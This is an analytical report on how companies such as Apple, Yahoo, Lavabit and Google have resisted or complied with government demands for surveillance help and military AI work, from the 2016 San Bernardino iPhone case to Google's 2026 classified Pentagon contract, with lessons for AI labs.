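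Before applying the test, the judge had to decide whether the Act covered this kind of order. In its reply brief of 15 March, Apple (2016) argued that the Act only lets judges fill gaps in existing laws. For example, a statute lets a court order a jailer to produce a prisoner as a witness but doesn't cover where the prisoner sleeps if the testimony takes two days, so the Act lets the judge decide. Apple said the Act does not let a judge grant a power that Congress has debated and withheld. Congress had narrowed a 1994 law on carriers' help with wiretaps, against the FBI's wishes, and in 2015 the administration dropped a plan to extend it. Apple quoted an email from that August in which Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, called the mood in Congress hostile but said "it could turn in the event of a terrorist attack".

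The government replied that Congress had written the Act broadly in 1789 so that courts could deal with unforeseen obstacles. A bill's failure to pass proves little, because legislators may drop it for many reasons, including a belief that the courts already have the power. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) presented the case as an ordinary one of a company obstructing a lawful warrant.

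Apple had designed the phone, still owned its operating system (which it licenses to users) and controlled which software could run on it. The government argued that this tied Apple closely to the search. Apple answered that it neither owned nor possessed the phone and had no existing way into it. It had a reasonable point about the facts of the 1977 New York Telephone case, in which the company's lines were carrying an illegal business while the FBI investigated, whereas the San Bernardino attack was over. But Apple had weakened its own argument by designing the iPhone so that only Apple could sign its software, which meant it could not refer the government to someone else, as a car maker could to a locksmith.

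**Burden.** Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's manager of user privacy, estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers and other employees two to four weeks. They would have to write new code, shrink the operating system to fit in less memory, test it, log everything in case a court later questioned the method, and build a secure room where the FBI could guess passcodes. Using the low end of the estimate, the government argued that assigning six of 100,000 employees for two weeks was a small burden for a company that earned hundreds of billions of dollars a year and wrote software for a living. The government was also willing to pay.

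The government had the better argument about the amount of work involved, but Apple objected mainly to the kind of work. New York Telephone already used pen registers for its own purposes, and the Supreme Court had noted that they were "by no means offensive" to the company. Apple had never built a tool like the one the FBI wanted and thought it too dangerous to build. The government cited later cases in which courts had made phone companies "program" their equipment, but those companies already had the tracing capability for their own use, and in one case the programming took less than a minute.

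Apple also argued that the burden would not stop at one phone. In February Neuenschwander said that each further request would need its own tailored version, so the work would mount up. In March he said that adapting the finished tool to another phone of the same model would take minutes. The two statements can be reconciled, since a different model or version of iOS might need much more work. Still, Apple needed the first to make the tool sound laborious and the second to make it sound dangerous.

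The government's claim that the case concerned a single iPhone was weaker, because its legal theory could apply to other phones even if the software it wanted could be limited to one. Comey told Congress that he would "of course" use the All Writs Act again, and Manhattan's district attorney spoke of thousands of phones.

The government said that only Apple could help open the phone, but Apple replied that the FBI had not shown this. Comey did not know which other methods the bureau had tried when a congressman asked him. Several security experts thought the NSA could open the phone, but the government argued that it had no duty to ask other agencies. Apple also doubted the value of the contents. San Bernardino's police chief had said there was a reasonably good chance that the phone held nothing useful, and agents had found two of Farook's other devices smashed in a dumpster behind his home,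 though he had not destroyed this one.

Apple also made a constitutional argument, which may matter more to AI labs than its other arguments. Courts had held that computer code can be speech under the First Amendment, and the government generally may not force people to say things they disagree with. Neuenschwander listed the choices engineers make in writing code, such as language, structure and algorithms. Apple argued that the order would make it write a message it opposed and endorse it by signing it. The government answered that the code was functional and had no audience, that Apple could write it however it liked, and that any effect on speech was incidental to removing a barrier to a search. Apple also claimed that forcing its engineers to do work contrary to their values violated due process. Some of those engineers said they might quit rather than do it.

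The Justice Department also said in a footnote that if Apple would not do the work, the government might demand the company's source code and electronic signature so that the FBI could do it. Apple called the security implications catastrophic. The nearest equivalent for an AI lab would be an order to hand over its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it.

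### The ruling in Brooklyn

While the California case was under way, Apple won a ruling in New York. Drug Enforcement Administration agents had seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, a methamphetamine suspect, in June 2014 and waited a year before seeking a warrant to search it. The phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could extract its data with existing tools. Apple told the agents it would do so if a court ordered it to, and helped draft the order.

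Orenstein declined to sign. Judges usually considered requests for such orders *ex parte*, with only the government present, and he wanted to hear from Apple on whether the Act allowed them. Once he asked, Apple changed its position. Apple (2015) explained that it had not challenged earlier orders because it had taken no part in the proceedings that produced them. That explanation is true but incomplete, since Apple had drafted wording for the orders. Feng pleaded guilty a week later, but the government pressed on, saying it was still looking for his suppliers and customers.

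On 29 February 2016 Orenstein ruled for Apple on every point. He rejected the idea that the Act lets a court order anything Congress has not expressly forbidden, and held that Congress's refusal to pass a law granting this power counted against the government. He also found that none of the three *New York Telephone* factors justified the order. By then a dozen similar disputes were pending around the country.

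The Brooklyn ruling went further than Apple would have needed to win in California, because Apple could easily open Feng's phone and Orenstein still refused to make it do so. But the ruling carried little legal weight, because a magistrate judge's decision does not bind other judges. The government asked a district judge in Brooklyn to overrule Orenstein, and Apple was still filing briefs in that dispute in mid-April. Later that month someone gave investigators Feng's passcode, and the government dropped its request.

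### How the FBI got in

Judge Pym had set a hearing for 22 March. On 21 March the government told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone, and on 28 March it reported that the method had worked. She then withdrew her order without deciding whether it was lawful.

Amy Hess, a senior FBI official who had testified to Congress about the phone, later worried that her staff had known of a way in and had let her and Comey mislead legislators. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that they had not, since the FBI had no way into the phone when Comey testified or when the government first went to court. But it also found that the FBI had not properly looked for one.

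Two units of the FBI's technology division could have helped. The unit that extracts evidence from devices, mostly for criminal cases, led the search for a way into the phone. The chief of a separate hacking unit, which had classified tools, said nobody had asked him. He believed a long-standing policy kept his tools out of criminal cases. At a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the government applied for the order, he heard a general appeal for ideas and began calling his contractors. He knew one of them was almost 90% of the way to opening this model of phone but had put the project aside. The contractor finished the work at his request, came forward on 16 March and demonstrated the method to FBI leaders on 20 March.

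The chief of the evidence unit told the inspector general he was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go ahead, and admitted asking his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Hess called the phone the "poster child" for the FBI's wider campaign over encryption. The FBI disputed part of this account, saying the contractor had developed the method on its own, but three managers' testimony fitted the inspector general's version better.

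Apple's supporters had said all along that the FBI wanted a precedent more than the data. The inspector general's findings support a milder version of that claim. At least one unit chief cared about the lawsuit, and nobody checked his assurance that only Apple could help before the government repeated it in court. There is no sign that the FBI's leaders knew the assurance was unreliable.

The phone turned out to hold only work information and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

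Neither dispute set a binding precedent, largely because an order under *New York Telephone* depends on the government needing the company's help. Once someone else can provide that help, the government loses its grounds for the order. Only an appeals court could have bound other judges, and neither case got that far. The next company to receive such an order can cite Orenstein's reasoning, and the government can still cite the Supreme Court's 1977 decision.

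### Why Apple could afford to refuse

Apple paid legal fees and faced some public anger for refusing. It paid no fines, because the order allowed it to object. The government did not threaten to cut off unrelated business, though it made that threat against Anthropic ten years later. Apple sold mostly to consumers and had no large federal contracts like the ones AT&T or Qwest had to consider.

The government also made the case public. The FBI moved to unseal the papers and notified the press, according to *Apple v. FBI*, a case file kept by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. Officials presumably expected the public to support them because the phone was a terrorist's. Apple responded at once with an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), which a gag order would have made illegal. In it, Cook described the software as a master key to hundreds of millions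 of locks.

Publicity brought Apple allies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, which signed a joint brief, and even AT&T, which filed its own. Police associations, the county's district attorney and families of some victims filed briefs supporting the FBI. Current and former officials were also divided. Ashton Carter, the Secretary of Defense, said he was not a believer in back doors, and Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, said that unbreakable encryption made America safer.

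Ordinary Americans were more divided. In a Pew Research Center survey that February, 51% said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from about the same time found 46% agreeing with Apple's decision to oppose the order and 35% disagreeing. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Pew gave one argument for each side, while the Reuters/Ipsos question spelled out Apple's fears about future cases and hackers. Apple did not have an overwhelming majority behind it, but it had enough support among its customers and the rest of its industry to make resistance respectable.

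Privacy was also good for Apple's business, though the two sides disagreed about whether that was its motive. The Justice Department said Apple had made a marketing decision to build phones that investigators could not open even with a warrant. Apple answered that it had run 627 advertisements in the United States since introducing passcode-based encryption in October 2014, and that none promoted the phone's ability to block police. Comey and Orenstein both accepted that the company was sincere. Unlike the carriers, Apple could not have helped in secret once the case was public.

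The dispute ended because a contractor gave the government another way into Farook's phone. Had the contractor failed, Apple would have had to defend its refusal before Judge Pym, who had already ruled against it without hearing its side, and then perhaps before the Supreme Court, where it had vowed to take the case. Nobody knows whether Apple would have won. Its refusal protected every other iPhone from a tool that Apple would have had to build and then guard, though the government still got into Farook's phone.

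### What happened to the backups

Apple behaved differently out of public view. The backups it had given the FBI were readable only because Apple kept a key, and it could have ended that access for future backups by letting customers hold the only key. In January 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had planned to do this, had told the FBI, and had dropped the plan about two years earlier after the bureau objected. Reuters could not establish that the objection was the reason. Apple may also have worried that customers who forgot their passwords would lose their backups. If the FBI did persuade Apple, it privately got something close to what it had failed to get in court, and on a much larger scale, because most people's backups contain much of what is on their phones.

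Apple reversed itself in December 2022, when it announced Advanced Data Protection, a setting that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The FBI said it was deeply concerned. The setting is off by default, so Apple can still hand over the backups of anyone who has not turned it on. The feature later brought Apple into conflict with the British government.

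## What happens to a firm that resists a secret order?

Apple could appeal to its customers in 2016 because the FBI chose to make the case public. A firm that receives a secret order can challenge it in court, but it cannot appeal to the public for support. Yahoo fought surveillance directives in 2007 and 2008, the email provider Lavabit resisted handing over its encryption keys in 2013, and Apple received a secret British notice in 2025. All three eventually gave the government at least part of what it wanted.

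### Yahoo in the secret court

Yahoo received its orders under the Protect America Act, an interim law of August 2007 in which Congress approved part of the post-2001 surveillance. The law let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, authorise surveillance for up to a year at a time of people reasonably believed to be abroad, and direct communications firms to help. No judge approved individual targets. Yahoo refused to comply, so the government asked the FISA court to compel it.

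Yahoo's main argument was that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, required the government to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. The government replied that Yahoo could not raise this because the rights belonged to its customers. The judges disagreed, since the Act let a provider challenge a directive's legality and did not limit the grounds. ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), written by the law firm that represented Yahoo, calls this win crucial. Without it, nobody could have tested the directives until prosecutors used the results in a criminal trial.

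Yahoo lost on everything else. The FISA court ruled against it on 25 April 2008, and the appeals court agreed on 22 August. In *In re Directives*, the appeals judges reasoned from cases in which courts had excused officials from getting a warrant because their purpose went beyond ordinary policing, such as drug tests for school athletes. They said foreign intelligence had such a purpose and warrants would slow it down. The surveillance still had to be reasonable, but the judges gave national security the greatest possible weight and thought the government's safeguards for Americans were good enough.

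Yahoo came under pressure to obey long before that appeal ended. Its lawyers could not read the April ruling until four days after the judge issued it, and they could not take notes when they did. On 5 May they received a copy, along with a demand to say the same day whether Yahoo would comply. They filed an appeal instead. In its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014), filed in May 2008 and kept secret for six years, the Department of Justice asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. On that schedule Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight.

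Under the motion, fines would start only if the court refused to suspend its order and Yahoo then failed to comply for another 24 hours. The court refused, and Yahoo began handing over data while its appeal continued. According to the NZ Herald, the Justice Department later defended the threat of fines as a way to secure compliance with a lawful court order and said it had sought penalties only after Yahoo had litigated.

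Yahoo also had to argue its appeal without seeing much of the evidence. The government gave the judges a classified appendix longer than the set of papers both sides shared, and Yahoo's lawyers did not see it until August 2014. It included a January 2008 ruling on the government's procedures for choosing targets, which might have helped Yahoo's case. The government also assured the appeals court that it kept no database of incidentally collected information about Americans it had not targeted, which Yahoo could not check. Searches of the collected data for Americans' messages later became the main dispute over Section 702.

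Elizabeth Banker, the in-house counsel who managed Yahoo's case, wrote in 2014 that the company fought because it was the right thing to do and expected no publicity. Companies usually describe themselves this way, but Yahoo's claim is easier to believe because the case was secret, and its outside lawyers had expected to wait 25 years before they could tell anyone. The secrecy also counts against the Verizon executive's theory that internet firms resist to impress their users.

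Yahoo's refusal delayed the surveillance by several months and confirmed that providers could sue. It may also have made refusal harder for other companies. The Intercept (2014), citing the Washington Post, reported that officials used the ruling to press them to join PRISM, the NSA programme that collected users' data from American internet firms. The Department of Justice has pointed out that the FISA Amendments Act contains many of the safeguards the appeals court relied on, and some stronger ones. But Congress passed the act six weeks before the appeals ruling, so the ruling cannot have produced them.

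The appeals court published a censored opinion in January 2009 that omitted Yahoo's name. After Snowden's leaks, Yahoo asked the FISA court to release the records, and in mid-2013 the government agreed to let the company identify itself. About 1,500 pages were released in September 2014 and more in 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo said the documents showed the value of later reforms, including the outside advocates whom the FISA court can now appoint to argue against the government.

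### The scanning of Yahoo's mail

In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly written software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for something US intelligence officials had specified. According to Reuters' sources, chief executive Marissa Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell decided to obey a classified order partly because they expected to lose in court, though some employees thought Yahoo could have won.

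Mayer and Bell went to the engineers who ran the mail system without involving the company's security team. The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had installed it. Alex Stamos, Yahoo's chief information security officer, reportedly told his staff that the decision had hurt users' security and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read stored mail. He left for Facebook in June. His public announcement did not mention the scanning, so the claim that he left because of it rests on anonymous sources.

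Yahoo called the report misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", which left open whether it once had. The New York Times then gave a narrower account. It reported that a FISA court judge had ordered Yahoo to look for a digital signature that a state-sponsored terrorist group used in its messages, and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam and child abuse images. If so, a judge approved this particular search, which does not happen under Section 702. The Times and the earlier report also differ on how much new software Yahoo had to write, and the order itself remains secret. Bell asked the Director of National Intelligence to declassify any such order so that Yahoo could explain itself. The telephone carriers had been in much the same position when their customers sued.

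Both episodes involved Yahoo, seven years apart. By 2015 the company knew the consequences of fighting and what it had achieved, and this time Mayer and Bell chose to comply. They were also able to keep the decision, for a few weeks, from the employees responsible for detecting strange software on Yahoo's servers. Employees at an AI lab might likewise encounter a secret order only as an unexplained change to a system they maintain.

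### Lavabit

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. Its owner, Ladar Levison, ran it almost alone. In June 2013 the FBI obtained a pen register order for the metadata of one Lavabit account. The courts kept the target's identity secret, but in 2016 the government accidentally released a document showing that it was Snowden.

Lavabit encrypted the traffic between its servers and its customers, so an FBI device on the line would have recorded nothing useful. In July, agents therefore obtained a search warrant for Lavabit's private keys, with a gag order. The same keys protected every customer, but prosecutors said their equipment would automatically discard everyone else's data. Levison offered to collect the target's metadata himself for a fee, but prosecutors wanted it in real time and did not want to depend on him.

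On 1 August Judge Claude Hilton refused to cancel the demand or lift the secrecy. Levison then handed over the keys printed on 11 pages, in type so small that prosecutors called it illegible. An agent would have had to type 2,560 characters without a mistake. Hilton held Levison and his company in contempt and fined them $5,000 a day until they supplied an electronic copy. Levison gave in two days later, on 7 August, and closed Lavabit on 8 August. He wrote on its website that he would not become "complicit in crimes against the American people" and could not explain what had happened.

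Closing the service worked better than Levison's other forms of resistance. The FBI held the keys to a service that no longer carried mail, though it might still have been able to decrypt traffic it had already recorded. But Levison lost his business and his users lost their accounts. Silent Circle, another encrypted communications company, shut down its email service within a day, before it had received any order. An owner with no outside shareholders can close a service overnight, but the directors of a large AI lab could hardly do the same.

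In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the government may demand keys that expose every customer, because Levison had not properly raised his main arguments before Hilton. Levison had attended an early hearing without a lawyer. Yahoo, which had experienced specialists from the beginning, did get a ruling, though it lost.

### Apple's British notice

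In Britain, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, with a senior judge's approval. A company that receives one must maintain the ability to help with investigations and may not reveal that the notice exists. If it disobeys, the Home Secretary can ask a court for an injunction, and ignoring the injunction would be contempt.

Apple's notice became public through a leak in February 2025, when the Washington Post reported that Britain had demanded access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves Apple without a key. Later that month Apple withdrew the setting for British users. It could not say why, but it repeated that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would, The Record reported. Nobody outside Apple knows how many people there were aware of the notice.

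Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. That seems right for British users, because Apple can again read backups that only the customer could open before. But Apple did not weaken the product elsewhere, and people outside the United Kingdom could still turn the setting on in late November 2026 (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

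Apple also had help from the US government, which Yahoo and Lavabit lacked. President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review. *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by Privacy International, a campaign group that is also suing, cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued another aimed only at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple had begun a new challenge to the narrower notice by August 2026. American pressure probably explains most of the narrowing. A US lab resisting its own government could not count on a foreign government's help in the same way.

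The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability to help the police that it already had. It argues that judges can authorise searches of homes, parcels and cars, and should be able to do the same online. It also says that elected governments and independent judges should make these decisions, not company boards. Security experts generally answer that if a company can read its customers' data, so can anyone who breaks into the company or bribes its staff. The text of the notice is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what it would make Apple do.

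Much of the litigation so far has been about secrecy. In March 2025 the government asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, to keep secret the existence of Apple's case and the names of the parties. The tribunal refused that April. On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. They found that confirming it would tell Britain's adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes them as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. Some of the British press reports the judges relied on had cited government officials.

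The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. The government could still withdraw the notice or settle the case to avoid saying more in public.

### How a Section 702 directive works

An AI lab in the United States would be most likely to meet a secret surveillance order in the form of a Section 702 directive. Section 702 replaced the interim law that Yahoo had fought, and it works in much the same way:

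1. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, and write rules for choosing targets and for handling Americans' data.
2. The FISA court reviews the certifications and the rules. It does not approve individual targets.
3. The two officials send directives to companies, which must provide the help needed and keep it secret.
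4. The agencies then give the companies email addresses, phone numbers or other identifiers to collect from, and can keep adding to the list.

A company can ask the FISA court to cancel a directive, and the court has 30 days to decide. A company that simply refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, the figure the government first used against Yahoo. A company that complies has its costs paid and gets immunity from its customers' lawsuits. According to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, intelligence agencies target hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year through these directives, and by the government's figures over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on the results.

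Until 2024 the law applied mainly to telephone companies, internet providers and firms that store or process data for the public. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that the law did not cover one company, reportedly a data centre operator, and the appeals court agreed. Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the law to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and some community facilities.

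The government argued that communications had moved to kinds of business that the drafters of the 2008 law had not foreseen, which left foreign targets out of reach for no good reason. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of Section 702, called the change one of the most "dramatic and terrifying" expansions of surveillance authority in history. He and others pointed out that the new definition could cover a landlord or a repair company. The Justice Department promised to use it only for the type of provider in the court case. That promise does not bind later administrations, and the public cannot check whether officials are keeping it because the type of provider is officially classified.

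The law probably already covered AI labs that run chat services before 2024, because they store and process conversations for the public, though no published ruling says so. The 2024 change matters more for the companies that own the buildings and servers the labs use. If a lab refused to help, or had promised its customers that it would fight such orders, the government could serve a directive on its data centre operator, and the lab might never find out. How much the operator could hand over would depend on who held the encryption keys. A landlord that sees only encrypted traffic could provide little, but a cloud company that controls the machines might be able to read prompts while the model processes them unencrypted.

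A Section 702 directive has to serve the collection of foreign intelligence from foreigners abroad. It could not make a lab supply a model for use in weapons, and nothing in the section plainly covers model weights. It is less clear whether the help a company owes could include changing its service so that a model flags certain conversations. Yahoo's scanning was apparently done under a different kind of order, but it suggests that officials might ask for such a change.

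### The law after June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had extended it several times that year while members argued over whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. A longer deal with moderate reforms seemed possible until Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the law.

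Orders made before the law expired remain in force for their full term, as Yahoo's directives did in 2008 after the statute that created them lapsed. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end of that term as 17 March 2027. Some legislators feared that a company would stop cooperating and sue, but Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a critic of the law, thought the FISA court would quickly order it to comply. It is less clear whether the government can send a first directive to a company that had none in June, which could matter to a data centre or a new AI lab.

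Supporters want Congress to renew Section 702 before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, has warned that any version passed next year would be "a very different 702". Wyden told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real reform.

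## Why did Google leave Project Maven in 2018 and accept classified work in 2026?

Google's arguments over military AI were about sales that no law obliged it to make, unlike the orders that Yahoo, Lavabit and Apple resisted. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after thousands of employees objected. In April 2026 it signed a much broader one despite objections from hundreds. The comparison is unusually close because Sundar Pichai was chief executive and the Pentagon was the customer both times, although much else had changed in eight years.

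### What Google did for Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Machine-learning software scanned the footage first and identified vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. It also let the military track individuals from place to place. By December the military was reportedly using it against Islamic State.

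*Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) revealed Google's role in March 2018. The company said it was supplying open-source tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data. It said the software flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". That may have been accurate, but it did not answer employees who feared that the flagged images would help someone choose whom to kill. Google was also more closely involved than "open source" suggests. In October 2017 a team from its cloud division visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would use the product, and Google engineers kept refining the interface with the military.

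Google had tried to keep the work quiet. It was a subcontractor to a firm called ECS Federal, under a contract that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes executives discussing the deal in September 2017. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried that the press would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. Aileen Black, from the defence sales team, expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but Google never did.

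Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, later told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million. In her emails, Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million, and mentioned a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept interpreted the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, though Black's wording could also refer to the Pentagon's whole budget for Maven. The sales team wanted more than one drone project. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, which became a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. She also described the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification as "priceless".

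### How the staff won in 2018

Details of the project appeared on an internal mailing list about a week before the Gizmodo story. Engineer Liz Fong-Jones also drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to colleagues quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Some employees thought Maven raised ethical questions that Google should discuss, and others were outraged. About 4,000 people signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and swear off "warfare technology". *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported that several employees had resigned by mid-May. The total eventually reached about a dozen.

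On 1 June 2018 Google said it would not renew its Project Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. The company finished the 18 months it had sold, and did not break an agreement or defy an order. Declining to renew is about the easiest way for a supplier to refuse.

Six days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

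These rules might not have excluded Maven. Injury is not clearly the principal purpose of software that labels trucks for an analyst, and Google had said all spring that its work was not offensive. Whether drone surveillance breaks international norms depends on where the drone flies and why. The principles left these judgments to Google's own reviewers.

They did have some effect. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the 2026 contract, credits them with Google's decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018. Google may have had less to lose by withdrawing than that figure suggests. Conger and Cameron had noted that Amazon and Microsoft already offered cloud services for secret data and that Google did not.

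### What happened to Maven without Google

The Pentagon allotted another $100 million to Maven a month after the news broke, while the petition was circulating. When Google's contract ended, another technology company took over the work. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that the new company would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, without the AI products. Google's ethics reviewers had approved this, according to The Intercept (2019).

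Palantir, a data-analysis company that does much of its business with governments, is now the contractor associated with Maven. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts Palantir's Maven "investment" at $13 billion, but that term is loose, so the figure is hard to compare with Google's few million. Maven has clearly grown, though. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the Pentagon has made Maven a core military system with multi-year funding and used it, with support from Anthropic's Claude, to select targets in the Iran conflict.

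The petition changed what Google did but had no visible effect on the military's capabilities, because several companies had the skills for drone analysis and at least one of them was willing to do it. The signatories had asked only for a change at Google, but the lack of effect on the military matters to anyone who treats Maven as a model for stopping a military programme.

### The pledge goes

Google began rebuilding its defence business well before it changed its principles. In December 2022 it won a share, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. On 4 February 2025 it removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from those principles. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, co-wrote the announcement, which cited a global competition for leadership in AI. He argued that companies in democracies need to work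 with their governments, or countries that do not share democratic values will set the terms.

Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". In one sense he was right, because Google apparently still weighs benefits against harms, as it did for most risky uses under its 2018 principles. But those principles also ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever the benefits, and Google dropped that exclusion in 2025. Turner objects that a company cannot weigh the harms of uses it will never hear about.

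The change was especially awkward for DeepMind. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that, according to Hassabis, the agreement under which he and his co-founders sold the lab to Google in 2014 ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018 the lab and several of its leaders signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

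By December 2025 Google's Gemini chatbot was running on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform open to all defence personnel. In March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversaw the Pentagon's AI programme, said classified networks would come next.

### The letter and the contract of April 2026

Google employees had been campaigning since February. About 800 of them joined 100 OpenAI employees in a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and more than 100 people at DeepMind signed an internal letter against weapons work. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, wrote to Pichai. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

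Six hundred Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work with the Pentagon, because the company cannot see what anyone asks its models to do on an isolated classified network. They wrote that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

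The letter's organisers said Google had proposed contract language to keep Gemini out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons that lacked appropriate human control. They thought these terms would be unenforceable because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). The Pentagon insisted on its "all lawful uses" clause, arguing that US law and military rules already set the limits.

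Google confirmed the next day that it had signed. The Decoder reports that the signing took place on the Monday, the day Pichai received the letter. If so, the letter came too late to affect the terms, though earlier protests could have done so. The contract itself is not public. What outsiders know of it comes mostly from The Information, a technology news site, which described these terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".
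- Google's models "should not be used for" spying on Americans en masse, or for running autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight".
- Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google will help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said that the words "should not be used for" only express a wish, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person intervenes between choosing a target and firing at it. Bullock thought the commitment on filters went further, because it would require Google to remove any safeguard built into Gemini that blocked a lawful use. An AI lab that cannot monitor its customer can still hope its model will refuse the worst requests,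 but Google gave up much of that hope by agreeing to this term.

OpenAI got somewhat more from the Pentagon in February than Google did. It says it kept full control of its safety systems, and Bullock read the published part of its contract as giving some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance. Unpublished clauses might weaken that guarantee, so the comparison is provisional.

Google says the contract extended an agreement from the previous November. A spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", meaning its software would send requests to Gemini without holding the model itself. Turner thinks this was misleading. He guesses, plausibly, that Google installs servers inside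 the military's closed network, so the requests never reach Google.

On the day Google confirmed the deal, Bloomberg reported that the company had withdrawn in February from a $100 million contest to build technology for drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The Next Web interprets this as a distinction between selling general-purpose AI and building a particular weapon. Google's conduct in 2019 fits that distinction, since it would not label drone video but was willing to rent ordinary computing power to the company that did. If executives see it this way, they may sincerely believe that their position has changed less than their critics say. But Gemini can do much of the analysis that once required Maven's contractors to build special tools, so the distinction rules out far less than it did in 2018.

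### After the signing

Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, but it never announced the contract internally. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. Signatures on the open letter rose to about a thousand. Within days the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with Google and six other companies, and DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions (AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026)).

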